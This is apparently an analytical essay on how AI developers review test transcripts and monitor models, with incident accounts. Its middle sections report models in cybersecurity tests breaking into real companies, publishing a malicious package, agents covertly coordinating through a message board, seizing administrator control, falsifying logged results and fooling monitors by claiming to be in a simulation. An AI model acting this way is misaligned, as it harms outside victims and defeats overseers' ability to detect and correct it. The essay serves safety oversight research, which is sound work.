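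This reasoning assumes that Sonnet 5's misses are independent. But a contractor who found a way to make one harmful request look innocent would probably have got others past Sonnet 5 too. Sampling contractors instead of exchanges might therefore have been better. Each contractor generated about 2,700 exchanges on average. Staff could have picked 3,000 contractors at random and read the conversation that Sonnet 5 rated most suspicious from each, flagged or not, in about 250 hours. If they had found no misuse, the number of contractors misusing the models would probably have been below 50, provided that Sonnet 5 could identify each person's worst conversation.

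Anthropic's reassurance also rests partly on most of the conversations being short. Mowshowitz disputes this kind of argument in a commentary also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on just one or a few steps, which a single conversation could solve. That seems right for someone already skilled, though probably less so for a novice. Either way, the length of a typical conversation is weak evidence about the few that would matter.

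No review of these transcripts could reveal other gaps of the same kind. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so no sample drawn for it would have included their transcripts. The company says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. A sample supports claims only about the transcripts it could have included, so somebody also has to make sure that the list of transcript sources is complete.

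### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Reading a transcript tells a reviewer whether one run failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each test request by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure. A model may refuse a request nearly every time but give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, so the request's "elicitation probability" is 1 in 10,000. The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger, so testers can use a small set to predict the highest probability in a much larger one.

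The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keeps the ten highest. It then fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and extends the line to rarer requests.

In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then cause a failure about once in 60 tries. Someone who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures, and could conclude from the rule of three only that the average failure rate was below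 0.3%.

The developer can also combine the forecast probabilities into the chance of at least one failure in use, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the formula for a random sample, except that each request has its own failure rate. A model can therefore be almost certain to fail somewhere even if no single request is likely to make it fail. With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

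Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten, but some missed badly, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it, which is useful in safety work because an underestimate is usually the worse mistake. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

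This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release, but it's weak evidence that one won't. The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same source. That's reasonable for ordinary users if the developer tests on past traffic, but attackers change their requests when they see what works. The ten highest scores can also vary a lot from one test set to another. The researchers expect the line to hold for large deployments, which handle billions of requests a day, but they checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion means extending the line a million times.

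The forecasts also depend on grading. In most of the experiments, the researchers avoided grading by calculating the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This requires no reading but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or more answers per request and searched them for a keyword. A developer that used an automated grader instead would have to monitor its false alarms. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 answers, every harmless request appears to have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 1,000, which hides the much smaller probabilities the method needs to measure. People could help most by reading the supposed failures from the ten highest-scoring requests, because only those requests determine the forecast line.

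### Choosing more informative test items

When the aim is to compare models, testers can often get by with far fewer questions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with two authors from UK AISI, applied a method from school and aptitude testing to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, or test questions. Item response theory estimates the chance that a model passes an item from three numbers:

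chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, which on a safety benchmark can mean its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises around this point. An item's information about a model is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing. For a given discrimination, this is greatest when P is 50% and falls to about a 25th of that when P is 99%.

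In adaptive testing, software picks the item that should best refine its current estimate of the model's ability, scores the answer, updates the estimate and repeats. On three of the benchmarks, about ten items chosen this way were enough to estimate a model's score on the full benchmark, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. This cut the cost by 97% to 99%. A person could easily read ten answers per benchmark and check the grader's verdicts.

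Adaptive selection explains only part of the saving, because random selection caught up quickly as the number of items grew. With 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks, and using 50 random items from the largest benchmark would cut its cost by 96%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that, across six safety benchmarks, adaptive selection cut the number of items about a hundredfold where items differed greatly in how well they distinguished between models, but saved less where they were similar.

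These savings don't apply to the search for rare failures. A request that nearly every model handles safely gives the software little information about how models differ, so adaptive testing will tend to skip it. Before they began, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all the models got the same result. But a request that 191 models refuse and one answers may be what a safety reviewer needs to see. Short tests are better suited to tracking a model's average behaviour during training, when developers may want to compare dozens of versions.

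They also share the weaknesses of the full benchmark. The item parameters come from automated grades of older models' answers, and a new model may find different items difficult. The researchers say their results don't show that a benchmark predicts safety in real use, or that the same items will stay informative for future models. A single safety score can also mislead, because models that did well at refusing harmful requests on two of the benchmarks tended to do badly on one that penalises refusing harmless requests, so a model could raise its average by refusing more of everything.

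The method can still help people decide which test runs deserve a closer look. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones may be behaving differently on part of the test. To check this, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on some items. A statistic for unlikely answer patterns flagged at least 80% of the runs in which models were told to be cautious only on some items, but it also flagged 10% of normal models. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because the answers resembled those of a stricter model. Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught most of the rest. A model trained to hide the change might be much harder to catch than one following an instruction.

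## What has review missed, and would more of it have helped?

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' computers during safety tests, and at Anthropic months passed before anyone noticed. Reading more transcripts at random would probably not have caught the harmful runs, because there were only a handful among more than 100,000. Simple software checks would have done much better. People could have helped most by checking beforehand that the test environments were sealed, and by following up on the early warnings, some of which they saw and set aside.

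### Four incidents at Anthropic

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic switches off its safeguards against hacking for these tests to measure the model's full ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

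In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get the text from its intended target, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and broke into that company instead. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it identified the company as real.

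Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on July 21. Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had identified all three cases by the next day. The earliest was from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

The search also missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. In that incident, according to Anthropic's September assessment, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the testing software kept the run going, and the model eventually broke into an outside system.

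Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer look. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

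### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

People at OpenAI did see warnings, according to the company's technical report on the incident. In May, AI agents in training began leaving each other notes in an internal software store that they were supposed to use only for installing packages. An internal team noticed the notes around May 26 and also found agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.

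A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the store, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. After the responders took the store offline and fixed the flaw, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Over the following week, new agents found another way onto the internet and broke into production servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

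Meta has since said that its models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The failures at Anthropic and OpenAI had several causes, and extra reading would have helped with only some of them.

| What went wrong | Would more human reading have helped? | What would probably have worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody read the record | Very little, unless people knew which runs to read | Automatic alerts for internet access; checking the isolation before the test |
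| The search covered the wrong transcripts | No | A complete list of test runs |
| No test posed the situation | No | A new test with an impossible task and signs of the real internet |
| A monitor accepted the model's stated reason | Somewhat | Running the monitor with and without the model's reasoning |
| People dismissed correct flags | Yes, if it meant more time for each flag | A rule to pause the run when in doubt |

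### Records that nobody read or searched

Six of the 141,006 runs in the July search were part of the three incidents. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000 runs. At five minutes each, that is 4,600 hours, and five minutes is far too little for a run in which the model worked for ten hours or more.

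Reading the longest runs first might have been much quicker, depending on how many harmless runs were equally long. Software was quicker still and found suspicious transcripts on the first day. Anthropic could have run the same search in April if someone had thought of it.

The question was also easy to answer, because these exercises weren't supposed to touch the internet. Any contact with a public address was a fault, whatever the model was trying to do. A person could have found the fault without reading any transcripts, by trying to open a public website from each machine in the exercise. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

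Better isolation would have helped less at OpenAI, where agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in software meant to restrict them. It also can't help when a test needs the internet. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and the model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited actions such as logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

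Every run of this kind would have triggered an alert for internet access, so that alert would have been useless here. An alert for submitted forms would have worked, but only if someone had foreseen the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and several other kinds of unwanted action on real websites, all of which the company considers much less severe than the break-ins. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

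Reading more of the 141,006 runs would not have caught the January incident, because it was not among them. It was found only because METR's investigation forced Anthropic to assemble the records again. METR had the same problem at OpenAI, which first gave it about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR substantially revised its account after OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen because they mentioned the message board.

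The search of 481 million transcripts makes another omission of this kind less likely, but it's only modest evidence about how often the software overlooks an incident in a transcript it checks. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and a search that caught just 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. People couldn't realistically have replaced the second stage either, because reading its 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take nearly 400 years of full-time work.

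### The test that nobody had written

Anthropic's testing before release had never included a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Reviewers had seen milder versions of the same behaviour. For example, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. More review of the existing tests would probably have found more such examples without showing how far a model would go.

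After the incidents, Anthropic built the missing test. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outside system or planting malicious software, 82% of the time. At that rate, someone who read three transcripts would have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. The right test can therefore save tens of thousands of hours of reading.

The 82% is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. The software running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs, again only when they said they were in a simulation. Anthropic isn't sure how worrying this is.

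A missing test can also lead people to choose the wrong model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls the decision a mistake.

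A later test of whether models explain away inconvenient evidence showed a clearer difference. On a scale where 10 is worst, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a sibling model trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8. Staff could have reviewed the original results for far longer without learning this.

Some human work on test design would have been worthwhile at OpenAI too. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and many of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution before they run it. This can take expertise, since ExploitGym's developers couldn't tell whether many of their own tasks were solvable.

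### Believing the model's explanation

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

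Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. The same monitor caught the internal research model largely because that model wrote that it had harmed a real company. Without that admission, the record looked like an ordinary exercise. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have people read the transcripts where the verdicts differ.

People at Anthropic made a similar mistake. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this. Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed," since their only basis was what Claude had said.

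The company changed its mind mostly because of a set of experiments. Researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to have come from real systems. During the actual run, the model's reasoning had clearly attributed only 1% of them to real systems. Researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, so its stated belief evidently didn't decide its actions.

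Extra human time did help here, though people had to question the transcript as well as read it. Anthropic's first account came out a week after the search began, and the fuller one took six more weeks. A developer that has to decide on a release within days may only get as far as the first account.

### Flags that people dismissed

More human attention would have helped most where software had already found a problem. Anthropic's models do reinforcement learning in training environments, many of them simulated. By spring 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one its software flagged. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

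This matters because Anthropic has found that environments in which a model can cheat contribute disproportionately to later misbehaviour. The company froze changes to its environments for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. It doesn't say how many flags people had wrongly dismissed, but a team that is falling behind has a strong incentive to clear flags quickly. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

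OpenAI's responders recognised the June 27 alert as real, worked out fairly accurately what the agents were doing, and still judged that the test could go on. More hours on the logs might not have changed that judgement. They might have decided differently if they had known what the internal team had observed in May, but even in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't grasped the significance of the message board.

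OpenAI now monitors agents' visible reasoning much more widely, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but an alert had already reached staff two weeks before the break-in. The company now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive, and this is probably the more important change. Under this rule, the June alert should have stopped the test, because responders had confirmed it was real.

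Under this rule, if a developer gets 100 severe alerts a month and staff can't settle 20 of them within half an hour, it has to interrupt its work 20 times, possibly for false alarms. People under pressure to avoid these interruptions may start to declare alerts false too readily, as Anthropic's reviewers did.

### Why transcripts are getting harder to read

Anthropic's seven harmful runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its proper target before it turned to the real company. The attack takes up only about the last eighth of the transcript, so a reader who stopped halfway would have seen a normal test.

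METR's investigation shows how little of this material people can read. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If all three worked ten-hour days, they had about eight minutes per transcript. Reading two million tokens at a normal pace takes around 100 hours, so one person working full time would need about 65 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

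The researchers therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents were often unreliable. One overlooked a large part of the data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One of those agents had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI reviewer suggested that the first had been too harsh.

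METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time wouldn't have made most of these errors. That is good evidence that people still read better than AI does, at least on complicated cases. But METR also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time it had. METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

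Reviewers also need more expertise to follow the work in the transcripts. A reviewer of a hacking test has to know which steps are a normal part of the exercise, and sometimes even an expert can't tell from the transcript who owns the machine under attack. The transcript may also be inaccurate. METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own actions in about 7% of transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but its software missed some, and subtler ones would be harder to find. Network logs that the model can't access are a useful check on both problems.

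Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, makes even an accurate transcript harder to interpret. In the main test suite for Claude Mythos Preview, the model showed signs of it in about 29% of transcripts. Upstox reported that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with what its developers wanted when it suspected a test, although Anthropic didn't think this was hiding important problems.

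In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation and behaved worse, apparently because it treated harm in a simulation as acceptable. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they think they are being tested. A reviewer who reads "this is only a test" in a transcript therefore can't tell from that line alone whether the model would behave better or worse in real use. Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts are one way to find out, but they take much longer than reading.

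Visible reasoning also leaves out some of what affects a model's actions. In the January incident, the reasoning from the early version of Opus 4.6 included no question about whether it had permission to attack, so a reviewer looking for an admission of wrongdoing would have found none. Models can also sometimes evade monitors.

### Automation bias and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's verdict over other evidence. Most research on it comes from aviation and medicine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students using only the instruments.

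Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, though less often than inexperienced ones. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

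People also miss more when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran a laboratory version of airport baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fatigue seems to matter less, at least over a single day. *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2010) found that radiologists' accuracy at detecting fractures fell from 0.885 before a day's work to 0.852 after it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

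These tasks took seconds or minutes, so the numbers won't apply directly to someone who spends an hour on a transcript and can consult a colleague. The closest evidence from AI testing is Park and colleagues' study of shopping assistants, in which auditors often accepted the software's judgements with little change.

Anthropic's reviewers made the opposite mistake when they rejected correct flags, and the baggage experiment may explain this better. Someone who has just dismissed 50 false alarms will expect the next flag to be false too. If reviewers miss 30% of real failures when only 1% of flags are real, they will miss about three of the ten real failures in a queue of 1,000 flags. Hiring more reviewers to clear the same queue faster wouldn't change that. Software that raises fewer false alarms might help, and so might planting known failures in the queue, as some airports do with images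 of weapons.

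## What is lost when testing time is short?

When testing time is short, developers mostly lose the work that depends on people and elapsed time, such as getting to know a new model, or fixing a problem and checking the fix. Software can run attacks and grade the results within hours if it has enough computing power. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, whose 24-hour test before wide internal use missed the most concerning behaviour.

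### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). By contrast, testers had six months for GPT-4 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

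The contrast with GPT-4 is a bit unfair, because GPT-4 was a big jump in ability and many of today's releases are modest updates. If testers spent six months on each update, they would often still be testing it when the next model came out.

Published figures since then don't show a steady decline either. Most of the figures in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who collected them from system cards and testers' reports with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them. The last row comes from Anthropic's system card.

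| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
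| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

METR's testing time rose from about a week to three weeks and then settled at around two, while UK AISI's fell. The table has too few entries to establish a trend, and companies don't publish a figure for many models. But every period listed is shorter than the 20 working days considered appropriate for most serious risks under an EU code of practice.

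In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model that limited how many requests they could send. Such limits slow even automated tests that could otherwise run quickly. If a test needs 100,000 requests and the tester's share of the limit is 500 an hour, the test takes more than eight days, running around the clock. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed both problems on companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them.

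What a tester can do in a few days depends on what is ready beforehand. An organisation with a finished set of automated tests may get useful results in three working days. Apollo Research first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, but had less time than that for testing. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Declining was more honest than giving a hurried verdict, but it left the public with one less outside opinion.

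A short testing period can also end before anyone has checked the first result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup, and its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. If METR had run out of time before people reviewed GPT-5.4's successes, it might have published an estimate about twice as high as its final one for that model. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and more computing power can't shorten that step either.

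### The 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new version of a model as soon as it looked acceptable in the tests run during training. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that, for 24 hours, Anthropic restricted the first usable version to a small testing group and kept it out of internal agent tools such as Claude Code, its coding assistant.

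During that time, specialists in alignment, security and model internals ran roughly a dozen assessments in parallel. They ran a larger version of the automated behavioral audit, and a variant that suppressed the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to see how the new model handled them. Security specialists tried to get the new model to steal the company's most important cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

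The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure. In one case it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them. The testers also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have done steps it had skipped. But they found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and they recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and staff got the model on February 24.

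The most concerning behaviour appeared in the monitored use that followed. Anthropic later gave three reasons why the test had missed it. The model that stages scenarios for the audit cannot easily simulate very long sessions, and the team would have needed many of them because many of the worst behaviours are rare. Keeping the group of testers small limited the risk, but they used the model in fewer ways than the whole staff would have. And with only 24 hours, people concentrated on the most blatant failures.

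A longer window would have solved only some of this. It would have helped with long sessions, because extra computers can run more sessions at once but can't make each one finish much sooner. The longest harmful run in Anthropic's hacking tests, for example, was too long to finish within 24 hours.

It would have done much less to make up for the small number of testers. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions, and 20 testers each run ten sessions a day. The chance that at least one of them sees the failure is about 2% in a day and 13% in a week. If 2,000 employees use the model at the same rate, the chance is 86% on the first day. Employees also bring tasks that nobody has tried before. Anthropic thinks the risk from Mythos Preview came mainly from its greater abilities and the new uses they made possible. Replaying requests that staff wrote for an older model can't reveal much about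 either.

Anthropic considers the exercise worthwhile and plans to repeat it. It wants to rehearse the tests on an earlier version of the model, so that people don't spend the testing period fixing broken test software, and to run more tests inside the tools staff use. Both changes seem at least as valuable as a few extra days of testing.

OpenAI took a slightly different approach with GPT-6 Astra, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff could use the model more widely as a coding agent. Software monitored everything the model did with tools and alerted people who could stop the work. OpenAI also paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules.

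The restricted period lets a developer collect evidence from real use while less can go wrong. But as with Anthropic's small group, limited use reveals fewer surprises. In its account of internal deployment, OpenAI doesn't say how long the period lasted or how many people took part, so the approach is hard to judge.

### Which work can more computers speed up?

Attacks, grading and scans can run on many computers at once. Anvil, for example, beat the bug bounties in only a day or two, and the replay of staff requests covered a week of use in less than a day.

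Other work can't be sped up by adding computers. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4. Researchers who want to know whether a changed belief lasts for a month have to wait a month. New tests can also take a long time to prepare. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a company had asked for a harder version of a hacking test, built on unpublished software flaws. Such flaws can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and Canal said EquiStamp would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy them.

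In a hypothetical schedule, a developer attacks a new model, reads the transcripts that software flags, fixes the problems it finds and tests again. Five people each read for six hours a day and spend 15 minutes on each transcript, so together they can read 120 a day.

| Step | Working days | With ten times the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacks the model | 3 | 0.3 |
| Software grades and scans the results | 2 | 0.2 |
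| People read 600 flagged transcripts | 5 | 5 |
| Specialists judge the worst cases | 2 | 2 |
| Engineers find the causes and fix them | 4 | 4 |
| Software repeats the attacks and grading | 5 | 0.5 |
| People read 240 flagged transcripts | 2 | 2 |
| Managers decide | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 15 |

Using ten times as many computers would shorten the schedule by nine days, to 15. Unlimited computers would shorten it only to 14 days, because people do the remaining work. With ten times as many computers and twice as many readers, the schedule would take 11.5 days.

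If the developer has only ten days, it will probably drop the fix and the second round of testing, because the other steps take 8.5 days with the faster computers. It would still learn about the problems in time to decide whether to release the model. Anthropic similarly described its 24-hour test as a coarse check on whether to go ahead.

More computers can make human review take longer. Suppose the developer uses them to run ten times as many attacks in the same three days, and the software flags ten times as many transcripts. The five readers would then need 50 working days for the first round. Many of the flagged transcripts would show the same problem, and software could group them. But somebody would have to check the groups, or the readers could miss a rare failure that the software grouped with common ones.

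### Minimum waiting periods

A fixed minimum testing period would stop companies from cutting the human steps to keep up with competitors. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one for internal use. Before a company could use a new version of a powerful model for anything except safety testing, it would have to file the version's hash with an auditor and wait. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the company couldn't later swap in a different version without the auditor noticing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to surface, for example in long tasks or in large groups of agents. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early to respond to a specific incident.

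Training could continue during the wait. annawang worries that if the rule blocked training, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and research advances would pile up between submissions. Letting training continue also allows the waits to overlap, so the delays don't add up. A developer that files a new version every week would still get one through every week, ten days after filing it.

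This design may discourage fixes. If testers find a flaw on day nine and engineers retrain the model to remove it, the weights change and the ten days start again. The developer might prefer to leave the flaw in the model and add a filter. The auditor could allow a shorter wait for small repairs, but then somebody has to decide what counts as small, probably under pressure from the developer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a narrower rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that AI development has reached its most dangerous stretch and needs to slow down enough to get through it safely. He suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

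This rule covers only research that makes models more capable, so staff could still use the new model for other work. It might not have prevented the incidents with Mythos Preview, some of which happened when employees gave it routine jobs. annawang's rule would have covered those jobs too.

Most of the debate about Amodei's proposal has focused on how much it would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland is a member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and favors a longer wait.

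Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They use the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so the two estimates are not independent. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

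Giving testers 60 days with every new model would cause a total delay of about four months. Gould and Bostock see such a short delay as a weakness, since Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two, but for safety testing it is mostly good news. Pausing a model's training helps testers less, because they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks to work on safety and security. Lifland's modelling suggests that this would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

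A waiting period doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the time well. The Mythos Preview case suggests that a strict wait could hold back some of the best evidence, which came from staff using the model for their own work. In the earlier example, ten days with the same 20 testers would still give only an 18% chance of seeing the rare failure. The developer would learn more if it let a growing number of staff use the model during the wait, with close monitoring and limited permissions. Under annawang's rule, the auditor would have to accept this as a form of safety testing.

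### Testing earlier versions

Evaluators can also gain time by starting before the model is finished. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for testing dangerous abilities earlier and for forecasting them before training begins. One reason is that a powerful model can do harm without being released, since someone inside the company could misuse it or an outsider could steal its weights.

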